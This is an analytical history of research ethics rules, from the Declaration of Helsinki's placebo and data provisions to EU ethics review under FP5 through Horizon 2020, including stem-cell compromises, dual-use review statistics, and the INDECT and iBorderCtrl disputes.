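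Drug regulators had a scientific reason to object to limits on placebos. If patients on a new antidepressant improve as much as patients on an old one, both drugs may have worked, or both groups may have improved for other reasons. Without a placebo group, it can be hard to tell which. Opponents of placebos reply that someone with a treatable illness should not have to go without treatment to give a drug company clearer data. Their argument is strongest in poor countries, where a trial may be patients' only way to see a doctor.

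The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to accept foreign drug trials conducted without its prior permission only if they followed the 1989 version of the Declaration or local law, whichever protected subjects better. FDA's *Human Subject Protection* (2008) replaced this requirement with "good clinical practice", a standard for running trials and recording their data. The FDA argued that the new standard set out responsibilities in more detail and gave better assurance that the data were reliable. It also objected that the WMA could change the Declaration without the FDA's agreement, which might confuse companies about what American law required.

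This last argument was weak because the FDA's rule referred to the 1989 version, so later amendments could not change the rule. Several people made a similar point when the FDA asked for comments. The disagreement about placebos probably mattered more. The FDA acknowledged that the US government did not fully support the 2000 text and gave placebos as its example. According to FDA Law Blog's *Fighting Back Against “The Constant Gardener” Perception*, the FDA had portrayed recent changes to the Declaration as an attack on placebos that could make new drugs harder to assess.

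In its *Letter Urging FDA Not to Undermine the Declaration of Helsinki*, the American consumer group Public Citizen accused the agency of pursuing a "long-held goal" of weakening the Declaration as the international standard. *FDA amended rule on non-IND foreign trials criticized* (2008) reported that health advocates continued to object after the rule became final. They had a point about control groups, since the FDA's definition of good clinical practice does not require that these groups receive the best proven treatment. On committees, however, the new rule was stricter than the text it replaced, the 1989 Declaration. The rule required an independent committee to approve a trial or give a favourable opinion before the trial began, whereas the 1989 text called only for comment and guidance.

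The change was also limited in scope. The new rule covered only a minority of studies, and the FDA kept using the 1983 Declaration as one of its standards for foreign studies of medical devices.

The World Medical Association has since moved some way towards the regulators. Its *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) allows a placebo when no proven treatment exists, or when there are compelling methodological reasons and patients who go without the best treatment face no additional risk of serious or irreversible harm. A trial could therefore give placebos to people with mild hay fever, but not to people with bacterial meningitis.

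### What changed in 2024

The 2024 text, the eighth revision, replaces "subjects" with "participants" throughout. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki 2022-2024 Revisions* (2024) explains that the working group that drafted the text made this change to show respect for people's rights and agency. Researchers should now also involve participants and their communities before, during and after a study, including in its design. Some people who commented on the draft wanted to add "where feasible", but the working group refused because it wanted to send a strong signal.

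The Declaration also applies to more people than it used to. The 2013 version was addressed mainly to physicians and encouraged others to adopt its principles. Now all "individuals, teams, and organizations" involved in medical research should uphold them, including a software engineer who trains a diagnostic system on identifiable patient scans. The working group decided against extending the text to health research in general or to non-medical studies of behaviour, so it does not cover a political scientist who tests whether a chatbot can change people's votes. The WMA still cannot enforce the Declaration, although the text states that no national law should reduce the protections in it.

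Earlier versions of the Declaration treated some groups as vulnerable and mostly tried to keep them out of research. The working group had heard that this could hurt the people it was meant to protect. If researchers never test medicines on children, for example, doctors have to guess at children's doses. The new text describes vulnerability as a situation that may change, and requires researchers to weigh the harm of excluding people against the harm of including them. Research on people in particularly vulnerable situations must still respond to their health needs, and they must stand to benefit from the results. Researchers should study a less vulnerable group instead if they can, unless excluding the more vulnerable group would worsen existing disparities.

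Committees have gained much authority since 1975. Their approval is now compulsory, as it already was in the 2013 version. They can recommend changes to research in progress, suspend it or withdraw approval. They need adequate resources, knowledge of local circumstances and at least one member of the general public. When researchers from one country work in another, committees in both countries must approve the project. This makes it harder for a team to move a risky trial to a country with weaker review.

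### Data, AI and later misuse

The Declaration covers research on identifiable data as well as on people's bodies. The 2024 text requires free and informed consent for collecting, processing and storing data that could identify a participant, and for any "foreseeable secondary use". If consent is impossible or impracticable to obtain, secondary research may go ahead only if a research ethics committee approves it.

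The Declaration of Helsinki refers researchers who keep data or tissue for many unspecified purposes to another WMA document, the Declaration of Taipei, which covers the governance of health databases and biobanks (stores of human tissue) and the rights of the individuals concerned. The Declaration of Taipei applies to health databases in general, while this part of the Declaration of Helsinki applies only to material from research participants. A committee must approve the creation of such a research database and monitor its use. Unlike most ethics review, this oversight continues for as long as people use the collection.

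The working group had considered restating participants' right to withdraw their stored data where possible, but relied instead on the reference to the Declaration of Taipei. One speaker at a meeting in Washington argued that "re-identifiable" data did not need a separate mention, because nearly all supposedly anonymous data could now be traced back to individuals. The working group kept the term because it thought too few researchers knew about the danger.

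The 2024 Declaration does not mention artificial intelligence, but the World Medical Association (WMA), in explaining the data rules, cites AI and machine learning among the reasons for strengthening them. The WMA has promised to keep the Declaration of Taipei up to date as data collection changes. Its concern, though, is participants' privacy and control over their data. Suppose that patients let a hospital use their records to train a system that predicts dementia. An insurer might later use the system to refuse cover to other people, whom the patients' consent, however well informed, would not protect.

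The Declaration's rule on risk has the same gap. Researchers must assess risks and burdens to the "individuals and groups involved in the research", and compare them with benefits to those people and to others affected by the same condition. As in 1964, the assessment can include benefits to people outside the study but not risks to them. The word "groups" narrows the gap slightly, since it lets a committee consider whether a study might stigmatise a whole community. Researchers should also consider how benefits, risks and burdens are distributed, and avoid or minimise harm to the environment. SACHRP reads an earlier version of the environmental rule as a broader duty to others affected by research. That reading may be right for a laboratory that pollutes a river, but it is hard to extend to harm done by someone who misuses a published method.

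The Declaration could even make misuse easier in one respect. It requires researchers to make their results public, including negative and inconclusive ones. This duty matters because companies that hide failed trials mislead doctors and waste the efforts of the volunteers. But the Declaration makes no exception for dangerous findings, so a team that discovered how to make a toxin more deadly could not cite it as a reason to withhold the result.

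The table compares the Nuremberg Code with three versions of the Declaration.

| | Nuremberg, 1947 | Helsinki, 1964 | Helsinki, 1975 | Helsinki, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Consent** | Always essential; nobody can consent for another person | Essential in non-therapeutic research; "if at all possible" in treatment; guardians can consent | Informed consent, preferably written; doctors can omit it in treatment if they give a committee their reasons | Free, informed and documented; representatives can consent; limited exceptions need committee approval |
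| **Prior review** | None by outsiders | None by outsiders | Independent committee comments and advises | Committee must approve, and can suspend research |
| **Who is protected** | People in experiments | Patients and other research subjects | Research subjects, with some concern for animals and the environment | Participants, including people whose identifiable data researchers use; some concern for communities, animals and the environment |
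| **Effects on society** | Results should be "for the good of society" | Benefits to others count | Benefits to others count, but the subject's interests come first | Benefits to others with the condition count; no rule on later misuse |

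## How ethics became a condition of EU research funding, 1991 to 2013

### Advisers on biotechnology

The World Medical Association cannot enforce its Declaration, but a funder can refuse to pay researchers who break its rules. The European Union was an unlikely funder to start this, because it had supported research largely to help industry. Even the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 182/1999/EC* (1999), which set up FP5, put a stronger scientific and technological base for industry first among the aims of EU research policy.

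Biotechnology made ethics a practical problem. In 1988 the Commission proposed common rules for patents on biotechnological inventions. Disputes over patenting living matter held them up, according to *Opinion on Ethical Questions Arising from the Commission Proposal* (1993) by the Group of Advisers on the Ethical Implications of Biotechnology, and they became law only in 1998. The Commission had created this group in 1991, partly because it worried about a growing gap with the United States. Noëlle Lenoir of the successor group says in *A revitalised European group on ethics and new technologies eyes the future*, an article from the EU's research news service CORDIS, that American researchers could use the idea of "sound science" to continue without obstruction. Europe's many cultures made agreement harder.

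European Sources Online (1997) reported that by December 1997 the Commission's president, Jacques Santer, wanted the advisers to cover new technologies in general. In their opinion on FP5, which BioWorld quoted, the advisers told the Commission to submit the projects it financed "to certain requirements and to an ethical evaluation". That December the Commission replaced them with the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies. The new group gave opinions on subjects such as tissue banks, embryo research and personal health data, but it advised on laws and policies, so someone else would have to judge individual projects.

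### From a clause to a procedure

Some of the standards for judging the ethics of EU-funded research came from outside the EU. In April 1997 the Council of Europe, a separate organisation that works on human rights, opened its Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine for signature in Oviedo, Spain. The Oviedo Convention puts the interests of the human being first and requires informed consent. Unlike the Declaration of Helsinki, it is a treaty, so it binds the states that ratify it.

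*Ethics for Researchers* (Pauwels, 2007), a guide written during a traineeship at the Commission, describes how an EU review panel applied the Convention to a 2005 proposal. The proposed study would have involved 1,000 infants and 16,000 schoolchildren and examined how early diet might prevent coeliac disease. The panel read Article 17, which restricts research on people who cannot consent, as requiring either a real and direct benefit to the child or minimal risk and burden. It concluded that the design contravened the Convention because an estimated 160 children would get no direct benefit and face more than a minimal burden.

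FP5 was the first framework programme with a general ethics clause. Article 7 of the decision required all research in the programme to respect "fundamental ethical principles, including animal welfare requirements". It did not define those principles or mention consent. The preamble added privacy and said it was necessary to consider the ethical aspects of new knowledge and technologies "and their application". That wording covers the use of research as well as its conduct, but Article 7 created no procedure for checking compliance.

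In December 2000 the EU proclaimed its Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 3 requires free and informed consent in medicine and biology, Article 8 protects personal data, and Article 13 protects scientific freedom. The Lisbon Treaty later made the Charter legally binding, but the Charter was already useful to the Commission because research ethics remained a national responsibility and the Commission needed values that every member state had accepted. CORDIS's *Delegates identify common ground for European action in research ethics* reports that at a 2005 conference for ethics committees, the research commissioner, Janez Potočnik, called the Charter a point of reference for all EU policy.

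FP6 introduced the review procedure in 2002. Times Higher Education's *Ethical legislation and conventions* (2003) reproduces the rule, under which the Commission would systematically review "proposals dealing with ethically sensitive issues", in particular those using human embryos and embryonic stem cells.

### The quarrel over stem cells

Embryonic stem cells can develop into many kinds of tissue, and scientists hoped to use them to treat diseases such as diabetes. But obtaining the cells meant destroying human embryos, usually ones left over from fertility treatment.

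The countries that contributed to the EU research budget had very different laws on embryo research. Times Higher Education's *How does the European Commission deal with ethical issues* (2005), which reprints a Commission memo, lists Belgium, Sweden and the United Kingdom as allowing scientists to create embryos for research by cloning. Denmark, France, Spain and others allowed scientists to derive new cells from spare embryos. Researchers in Germany and Italy could only import cells, while Austria, Ireland and Poland prohibited the research.

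When national ministers adopted the FP6 rules in September 2002, they excluded reproductive cloning, heritable genetic changes and the creation of embryos for research, but they could not agree on what to do about spare embryos. Times Higher Education's *Proposed Council Decision on the Specific Programme for Research* (2003) records a moratorium until the end of 2003, during which the Commission would fund embryo and embryonic stem-cell research only if it used cells already banked or isolated.

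The Commission then proposed to fund the derivation of new stem cells from spare embryos that had been created before June 2002 and donated by the parents (Times Higher Education, *European Commission proposes strict ethical guidelines on EU funding*). The proposal never got the necessary agreement. In April 2005 the Commission was still promising not to pay for deriving stem cells, though it would support work on existing ones.

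After the first call for health proposals under FP6, the Commission was spending very little on research with human embryonic stem cells. It was funding 25 projects that included some stem-cell research, but only two used human embryonic cells, at a cost of about €500,000.

The compromise carried over into FP7. According to the European Commission's *Statements by the Commission*, scientific evaluators first had to agree that a project needed embryonic cells. The project then had to pass review by a national or local ethics committee and by the EU. Finally, representatives of the member states voted on it. The Commission would not put forward any project that destroyed embryos, but it could fund later work on the resulting cells. It would not fund such work in countries where it was illegal.

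This is hard to defend as moral reasoning. Anyone who thinks it wrong to destroy embryos has reason to object to research that depends on it, and anyone who thinks it acceptable has little reason to leave that step to another funder. It worked much better politically, because countries kept their own laws and no government had to help pay for the act that opponents found most objectionable.

Under the compromise, the EU could also refuse to fund legal research. A Danish laboratory could derive new stem cells under national law but had to find funding elsewhere. The Commission stressed that its rules implied no judgement on any country's laws.

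Pauwels describes a consortium that planned training courses using embryonic stem cells from a Swedish company. One partner was in Norway, which then prohibited such research. The panel said the Norwegian partner must obey Norwegian law or do that part without EU money. It also wanted the courses to cover ethical arguments for and against the research, as well as the legal rules.

The Commission had promised not to fund research that all member states prohibited. But *Ethics for researchers* (2013), its later guide for applicants, says that it would fund nothing "that is not allowed in all Member States". Read literally, this would have let a single country, such as Poland or Austria, block projects that the compromise was meant to permit.

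### Review under FP7

Article 6 of the FP7 decision repeated the general ethics rule and wrote the three exclusions into the programme's main law. Scientific evaluators picked out promising proposals that raised ethical issues. From 2010, ethics experts screened these and decided which needed only national approvals and which should go to a full EU review. This full review was automatic for interventions on people and for research on non-human primates, human embryos or embryonic stem cells.

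Panel members read a proposal separately, then met to agree on a report. They considered whether the applicants understood the project's ethical and social effects, and whether its aims justified its methods. Their requirements became part of the grant agreement. They could also ask for a follow-up or audit once the work had begun. In *The Ethics Review of EU Funded Research Projects*, Karatzas describes this as the first process of its kind anywhere, but Karatzas ran the Commission's ethics review and so is not a neutral source.

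The report form also included a question about the short- and long-term social effects of a project's results. EU panels could therefore consider longer-term effects than American boards could under the Common Rule, though the form did not give reviewers the skill to assess them.

The Commission organised 1,766 full ethics reviews between 2007 and 2012, according to the *Sixth FP7 Monitoring Report* (2013). Panels found the safeguards insufficient in 805 cases and required changes. They flagged 158 proposals for audit. Only one project, in 2011, failed to reach grant negotiations because of its ethics review, although the report's summary states that no project had been stopped.

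Panels found fault with nearly half of the proposals, but there was only one refusal in six years. Applicants had a strong reason to accept conditions when the alternative was losing the grant. In 2012 there were also 19 resubmissions of proposals that had failed to meet the ethics requirements the first time. Reviewers changed many plans on paper, but the figures do not measure how many researchers then kept their promises, which the audits were supposed to find out.

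Medicine was the leading field among both the reviewers and the projects they reviewed. In 2004, about 35% of reviewers named health and medical sciences as their main field and 27% named bioethics, against 7% for technological sciences. Pauwels's percentages add up to more than 100, so some reviewers were probably counted twice. Panels could also include lawyers, philosophers and patient representatives, and the Commission wanted at least 45% of members to be women. Biomedicine and genetics accounted for 45% of the projects reviewed in 2004, and computing and communications for 8%.

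Computing remained a small part of ethics review under FP7. By May 2013 the programme had signed 1,864 grants in information and communication technologies, more than twice as many as in health, but in 2012 there were only 19 ethics reviews in computing and 58 in health. The automatic triggers help explain this, since a project that built software without experimenting on anyone would set off none of them. Karatzas acknowledged that biomedical ethics shaped how researchers and reviewers thought, and wanted to move away from that model for other research, but asked "where to go?"

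### What applicants heard about dual use

Pauwels's 2007 guide first defines dual use as technology with peaceful and military uses, then as any technology that can serve more than one goal, which is broad enough to include a kitchen knife. It advises projects to set up an advisory board to examine possible applications and review plans for exploiting and publishing the results.

One of its cases is a scanner that would use terahertz waves to find weapons, explosives and drugs in airports and stations. On the panel's advice, the project restricted the handling of dangerous materials to a small, experienced group. The project would also write an exploitation plan, for its advisory board to approve, to keep the results from criminals and terrorists. These measures deal with theft and uncontrolled release, but not with a government that buys the scanner lawfully and uses it to search demonstrators.

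By 2013 the Commission's guide defined dual use in research as potential misuse. The definition covered knowledge that criminals or terrorists could foreseeably exploit, dangerous biological, chemical or radioactive materials, and work with classified or restricted items. The guide did not rule out such research, but the Commission expected applicants to show that they understood the risks to society as well as participants, to have a strategy for managing them and to bring in independent expertise.

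The guide took much of its detail from biosecurity. It borrowed an American advisory board's list of worrying experiments, such as making a germ more contagious or a vaccine ineffective, and recommended access controls and reports of near misses. This advice can help a laboratory secure a virus, but it is much less helpful to a team that publishes its code on the internet.

Few completed projects seem to have reported dual-use issues. Researchers recorded 1,067 ethical issues across 3,220 projects with approved final reports. All but 25 concerned research on humans, work in developing countries, privacy or animals, so any dual-use issues were among those 25. Researchers may have had few such issues to report, or may not have recognised them. Karatzas (2010), in *Ethics Review and the FP7 Ethics Framework*, listed dual-use proposals among the challenges for reviewers.

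### INDECT

The best-known early dispute in computing concerned INDECT, a security project with a budget of almost €11 million. It aimed to build an "intelligent information system" that would help the police observe cities and detect threats. In 2009 the *Telegraph* called it an "Orwellian" plan to monitor the public for abnormal behaviour. The civil-liberties group Statewatch noted that members of the European Parliament, including Stavros Lambrinidis, one of its vice-presidents, had begun to question the Commission.

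INDECT had already been through ethics review. Tajani (2010), in *Answer given by Mr Tajani on behalf of the Commission*, explained that the review panel had agreed to funding once the project met the panel's requirements. One of these was a Project Ethics Board that would report to the Commission on "potential improper use of research results". Tajani defended having police on the board on the grounds that the results were for law enforcement, but promised to recommend adding an independent expert on ethics and data protection.

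EDRi, an association of digital-rights groups, complained in *INDECT* (2010) that police officers still dominated the board and that it had no privacy experts. Two documents had also disappeared from the project's website.

The project defended itself in an August 2010 document on its first year of ethics work. It reported that people working on INDECT found it discouraging to spend so much research time "explaining what the project is NOT about". It also reported an agreement not to publish anything that could harm law enforcement, national security, public safety or "organisational reputation". EDRi chose these passages to make a case against the project, but the inclusion of "organisational reputation" is damaging in any context. The police may have good reasons to hide how a detection system works, but protecting an organisation's reputation is not one of them, especially when outsiders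 are trying to judge whether its ethics board is doing its job.

The panel's condition also left much of the objection unaddressed, because the panel asked the board to watch for improper use, while many critics objected to the intended use, automated surveillance by the police. A project's board also has little to do once the project ends, which is when police forces might start using the technology.

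A study for the European Parliament analysed 91 FP7 security projects worth €443.2 million and, as Statewatch reported, recommended a comprehensive evaluation before any decision on future funding. Its options included separate examinations of privacy and fundamental rights. Each proposal had been reviewed before it started, but the study evidently did not take this as enough to show that the programme as a whole was acceptable.

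### How much came from Nuremberg and Helsinki

Histories of EU ethics review often begin with the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki. Kaffee and colleagues write that in the EU the Code set the precedent for consent in medical research, and the Declaration later set the standard for ethical medical research. In the same passage they cite the Commission's 2013 guide, whose account of the history starts with the same two texts.

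Good evidence links the EU's ethics requirements to the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki. The Commission's list of reference texts for FP6 included both, and Pauwels traces voluntary participation back to Nuremberg. Povl Riis, one of the architects of the 1975 revision of the Declaration, had also advised the EU on research ethics. The EU requirement to obtain a committee's opinion before starting work closely resembles the main innovation of that revision.

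Other duties have different origins:

| Duty | Main origin | What bound FP7 grantees |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | Nuremberg and Helsinki, then Oviedo and the Charter | National law and grant conditions |
| Committee approval | American boards and the 1975 Declaration | National law and a clause in the grant agreement |
| Data protection | European privacy law and the Charter | National laws based on a 1995 EU directive |
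| Animal welfare | EU animal-protection law | National laws based on a 1986 EU directive |
| Limits on embryo research | The political compromises of FP5 to FP7 | Article 6 of FP7 and a clause in the grant agreement |
| Precautions against misuse | Arms control and biosecurity | Export-control law and any conditions a panel set |

Animal welfare is the clearest exception. EU reviewers asked whether researchers could avoid using animals, use fewer or make them suffer less. The Nuremberg Code, by contrast, required animal experiments before human ones, and the 1975 version of the Declaration of Helsinki mentioned animal welfare only briefly.

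Data protection also differs from the Nuremberg Code, which allows no substitute for the subject's consent. The Charter allows the use of personal data with consent "or some other legitimate basis laid down by law", and makes an independent authority responsible for enforcing the rules. This model was far more relevant to a computer scientist with a million people's records than one based on a doctor's conversation with a volunteer.

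Kaffee and colleagues are right about the two codes' role in consent and medical research, and they claim no wider role for them. The familiar story leaves out too much to serve as a history of the whole EU procedure. Kaffee and colleagues also write that any EU-funded project undergoes an ethics review, but this was not true of FP7. By early 2013, FP7 had selected more than 20,000 proposals and organised a full review for roughly one in eleven.

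Neither code was legally binding on grantees. The grant agreement required them to obey the applicable legislation and FP7's ethical framework, and to obtain any necessary committee opinions and official approvals before starting the relevant work. They also needed the Commission's written agreement for any embryo research that was not already in their approved plan. Panels checked whether applicants followed relevant international declarations, so reviewers could still make demands based on the Declaration of Helsinki, which became contractual obligations once they were included in the grant agreement.

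## How EU reviewers judged projects under Horizon 2020, 2014 to 2020

Unlike FP7, Horizon 2020 required an ethics review for every proposal considered for funding. It also introduced checks on sensitive projects after work had begun. In 2019 the research commissioner, Carlos Moedas, called both changes substantial improvements. The Commission kept electronic records of its experts' decisions, and two teams published analyses of these records in 2021.

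### From the form to the grant agreement

Applicants began with the ethics issues table. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Mechanisms to prevent unethical research and funding* (2020) lists its eleven headings: human embryos and foetuses, human participants, human cells and tissues, personal data, animals, non-EU countries, environment and safety, dual use, exclusive focus on civil applications, misuse, and other issues. Applicants who answered yes to any question had to explain how they would deal with the issue. Those who answered no to every question had nothing more to write, which gave busy researchers a small incentive not to check their projects closely for ethics issues.

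Reviewers used "dual use" in its military sense. An *Ethics Summary Report* (2020) on a proposed maritime security project includes the questions experts answered. Under dual use, they had to decide whether the research had "the potential for military applications", and under misuse, whether it had potential for "malevolent/criminal/terrorist abuse".

Scientific evaluators then ranked the proposals. Declaring an ethics issue did not affect the scientific score. If applicants had declared no issues, ethics experts or trained staff usually pre-screened the proposal for any they had missed. At this point, these reviewers listed possible issues without judging them. A proposal with at least one confirmed issue went on to ethics screening.

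Ethics review varied between funding schemes. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds ambitious projects by individual scientists and their teams, used its own staff for pre-screening. The Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, which pay for research training and for researchers to move between countries, sent most of their top-ranked proposals straight to screening. Buljan, Pina and Marušić (2021), in *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, say that two or more outside experts did the screening. De Waele, Wizel and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics appraisal procedure in 79,670 Marie Skłodowska-Curie proposals*, say that one expert usually did it.

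If a proposal raised serious or complex issues, a larger panel carried out an ethics assessment. In one 2020 call the panel had three to five members. As under FP7, projects using human embryos or embryonic stem cells automatically received this deeper review. Other projects received it because, for example, they involved a severe intervention on people or took place in a country without adequate ethics rules. The panel usually asked the applicants for more information before giving its opinion.

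Experts could find that a proposal raised no ethics issues, clear it, clear it on conditions or, very rarely, refuse clearance. The conditions, called ethics requirements, became part of the contract. Applicants had to meet some before signing it, by rewriting the ethics section of their plan, and others by a set month of the project. A team planning interviews with refugees, for instance, might have to submit its consent forms and a committee's approval by the third month.

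Experts could also require a project to appoint an independent ethics adviser or advisory board if the issues were serious or the applicants had not shown that they could manage them. The experts could recommend an ethics check during the project, and the Commission could start one itself. Other ethics experts carried out these checks, using information from the researchers. If the Commission suspected a substantial breach of ethical principles or the law, it could order an audit. It could then change the grant agreement, or reduce or end the grant.

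Anyone could apply to be an ethics expert. The Commission's ethics department chose candidates based on their CVs and trained them before they joined a review. The training covered the headings of the ethics issues table, with extra courses on subjects such as data protection, security and medical research.

Horizon Europe has kept this sequence but changed some of the steps. The University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026) describes no separate pre-screening, and experts can now refuse clearance only after a second assessment. The ethics issues table no longer has headings for dual use and civil applications but has a new one for AI, and misuse now cuts across the other issues. Every ethics report also includes a general requirement to tell the funder about any substantial new issue that comes up during the work.

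### One refusal in 14,724

De Waele and colleagues examined the record of the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions for the whole of Horizon 2020. Researchers submitted 79,670 proposals, including 603 for public science events that the study left out. Applicants declared an ethics issue in 43% of the rest. Most proposals ranked too low for funding, so ethics experts never saw them. The experts screened 14,724, with these results:

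| Outcome | Applicant declared no issue | Applicant declared an issue |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 3,519 | 570 |
| Cleared on conditions | 2,721 | 5,554 |
| Refused clearance | 0 | 1 |
| Outcome missing from the records | 1,565 | 794 |
| **Total** | **7,805** | **6,919** |

Reviewers set conditions for 44% of the applicants who had declared no ethics issue and whose outcome is known. A system that relied on researchers to report their own problems would have let these projects go ahead unchanged.

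Refusals had been very rare under FP7 too. But the study leaves out full assessments, because the funding agency's database did not clearly identify the proposals that went on to one. Those proposals were the most difficult cases, and panels may have refused some of them.

Experts marked 458 proposals, about 3%, for a later ethics check. De Waele and colleagues suggest that so few needed one because the early review had worked well. The study has no data on how many of these checks took place or what they found, so the low figure could equally mean that experts were too trusting. Administrative convenience also affected how many proposals were marked. In 2014, experts marked 21 of 23 proposals in one scheme because it funded regional and national fellowship programmes whose research topics were not yet known. This created unnecessary work, and from 2015 they marked none in that scheme.

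Checks also depended on researchers submitting their documents on time. TRESSPASS, another Horizon 2020 project, worked on border control. One partner used collections of images of people walking, mostly in public places, without asking for their consent. AlgorithmWatch's *TRESSPASS* reports that this partner finished its data-protection assessment too late for the ethics check in October 2019, so the reviewers could not examine the image collections.

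About a quarter of the issues experts flagged in the Marie Skłodowska-Curie record concerned personal data, and that share rose after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. De Waele and colleagues say this may be "overkill" and would transfer most data-protection questions to specialists, leaving consent to the ethics experts. That could give ethics experts more time for other issues, but it would also separate questions that often belong together, as they did in TRESSPASS.

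De Waele, who extracted the data for the study, worked for the agency that ran these grants, and the agency approved the study's protocol. An employee may be inclined to see a low number of checks as a success, though this does not make the figures wrong.

### What applicants missed

Buljan and colleagues studied 8,482 top-ranked proposals from 2016 to 2019 for Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships and doctoral training networks, and for ERC grants. Experts cleared 58% of them only on conditions. They set conditions for 86% of the training networks, which involve several institutions, and 57% of the individual fellowships.

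In the conditionally cleared proposals, applicants had identified about 8,000 issues and experts found more than 18,000. The gap was widest in the physical sciences and engineering, the broad group that included computing:

| Field | Issues found by applicants | Issues found by experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 3,719 | 7,652 | 2.1 |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2,916 | 6,055 | 2.1 |
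| Physical sciences and engineering | 1,367 | 4,576 | 3.3 |

Buljan and colleagues suggest that many engineers do not realise that testing a prototype or software on people raises an ethics issue. Applicants were better at recognising the familiar issues of research on humans and animals. They did worse on work in non-EU countries and on environmental safety, perhaps because they saw these as paperwork rather than ethics. They also under-reported dual use, civil applications and misuse. Buljan and colleagues found no improvement in applicants' performance over the four years and no difference between countries with strong and weak research records.

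The finding that experts saw twice as many issues as applicants did probably makes applicants look more ignorant than they were. The study left out all proposals that experts had cleared without conditions, whose applicants were the most likely to have filled in the form correctly. The extra issues also varied in importance, and a forgotten permit to export soil samples would count as much as a plan to deceive children.

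The conditions differed greatly between funders. The median ERC proposal received eight requirements, and the median Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship received three. Fellowship holders could meet 99% of their requirements after signing the contract, but ERC researchers could meet only 26% of theirs then. Experts required an ethics adviser for 15% of the conditionally cleared ERC projects and about 1% of the fellowships. ERC research may be riskier, but a gap this large probably also reflects the different habits of the two organisations that ran the reviews.

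This study has weaknesses similar to De Waele's. Pina worked for the same agency. The records lacked the Marie Skłodowska-Curie proposals that had gone to full assessment, and the researchers could not read any of the proposals. They therefore treated the experts' opinion as the "golden standard", so the study can show what applicants missed but not what experts missed.

### Was dual use rare, or did reviewers overlook it?

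Experts screening Marie Skłodowska-Curie proposals rarely flagged military use or misuse. Dual use made up between 0.18% and 1.33% of all flags in any one year, and misuse between 0.28% and 1.23%. Over seven years, experts raised about 27,000 flags, of which 163 concerned dual use and 195 misuse, so they raised dual use in at most 163 of the 11,274 proposals on the main funding lists, or 1.4%.

The figure for civil applications was zero in every year, which may only reflect how the agency kept its records. De Waele's table of experts' flags includes a "general" heading that existed only for ethics requirements, and Buljan and colleagues report that the records of requirements had no heading for civil applications. Experts may have had doubts about a project's civil focus that could not appear in the table.

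The low figures are probably partly accurate. The Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions fund people in every field, and a fellowship in medieval history or cell biology is unlikely to have a military use. The experts had an explicit question about military use to consider, and they knew that EU law required projects to focus exclusively on civil applications. Buljan and colleagues also found the most dual-use issues in the physical sciences and engineering, as one would expect.

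However, the figures changed too quickly for changes in the research alone to explain them. Experts raised 50 dual-use flags in 2015 and six in 2018, although there were more proposals on the main lists in 2018. The experts, their instructions or the way they recorded issues probably changed. Applicants also declared misuse as an issue more often, from ten times in 2014 to 64 times in 2020, while the total number of issues they declared rose by only about half.

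Applicants certainly overlooked some cases. They declared dual use only 140 times across all submitted proposals. If these proposals succeeded at the average rate, about 20 of them reached the main lists, where experts flagged dual use 163 times. The gap is large even if some proposals received more than one flag.

It is harder to tell whether the experts themselves overlooked many cases. They worked from project plans, and a plan for a better image-recognition method may not mention weapons. To find out, independent reviewers would have to reread a sample of cleared proposals or trace who had used the results several years later. Neither study included such a check, so the figures are best read as a minimum.

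Reviewers could be persistent when they found something to object to, as they did in the maritime security proposal. The consortium wanted to build a patrol platform with aerial and underwater drones and test it in exercises on drug trafficking, sea rescue and terrorism. The panel flagged dual use, civil focus and misuse. Its main worry was that the consortium openly aimed to make Europe's defence industry more competitive and named the defence market as a main target.

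The applicants replied that this was "not the best choice of words" and offered to write "providers of security technologies" instead of "defence industry". After a screening, an assessment and two requests for information, the panel decided in April 2020 not to clear the project. It accepted that defence companies could take part in civil research, but did not accept that this project was exclusively civil.

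The panel was right not to accept a change of wording as a change of purpose. But it relied heavily on what the applicants had written, and a consortium with the same plans but a more carefully worded proposal might have given it much less evidence. In its comments on misuse, the panel worried that criminals or terrorists might get hold of the data or the technology, but did not discuss how the platform's lawful users might abuse it. The case also came from a call for security research, so it falls outside both 2021 studies, and their figures are of little use for assessing the projects in which military use was most likely.

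### iBorderCtrl

The best-known ethics dispute of Horizon 2020 concerned iBorderCtrl, a lawful civilian system for checking travellers from outside the EU. In 2016 the European Research Executive Agency, which manages many EU grants, signed an agreement with a consortium to develop it. The EU paid the whole cost, about €4.5 million.

*Klageschrift* (Breyer, 2019), a claim to the EU's General Court, describes how the system was supposed to work. Before setting out, travellers would answer questions from an animated figure on a computer at home. Software would analyse video of their faces for signs of lying. At the border, a guard would see a risk score based partly on the result.

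Researchers at Manchester Metropolitan University, a member of the consortium, had invented the lie detector and were selling it through their own company. In a 2018 experiment with 30 people, the detector correctly classified 75.5% of true answers and 73.6% of false ones. At that rate, it would treat about one honest answer in four as a lie. According to Patrick Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*, nobody outside the university had published an assessment of the technology, and independent scientists doubted that facial "micro-expressions" could reveal lies at all.

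The Commission defended the project by pointing to an independent ethics evaluation. It refused to release it, according to Breyer, so the public does not know what the reviewers required. The project's list of documents shows some of the ethics work that followed, including an ethics adviser's reports, a plan to reduce the risk that profiling would stigmatise people, and a review of legal and ethical questions across the EU. The reviewers may have demanded these, or the consortium may have offered them.

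The ethics work therefore covered more than the treatment of test volunteers, but it had a serious gap. The project had not evaluated the lie detector's error rate, or whether it was higher for some groups, as the home affairs commissioner admitted when Breyer asked in the European Parliament. Without those figures, nobody could tell whether a plan against stigmatisation was working.

Consent was also of limited use, because volunteers could refuse to take part in a trial, but the consortium acknowledged on the project's website that lie detection at a real border could not be voluntary and that no law yet allowed it. The consortium planned to encourage "such legal reforms" by approaching members of the European Parliament, the Commission and border authorities. Meanwhile, the Commission said publicly that iBorderCtrl was only research, with no plans to put a working system into use.

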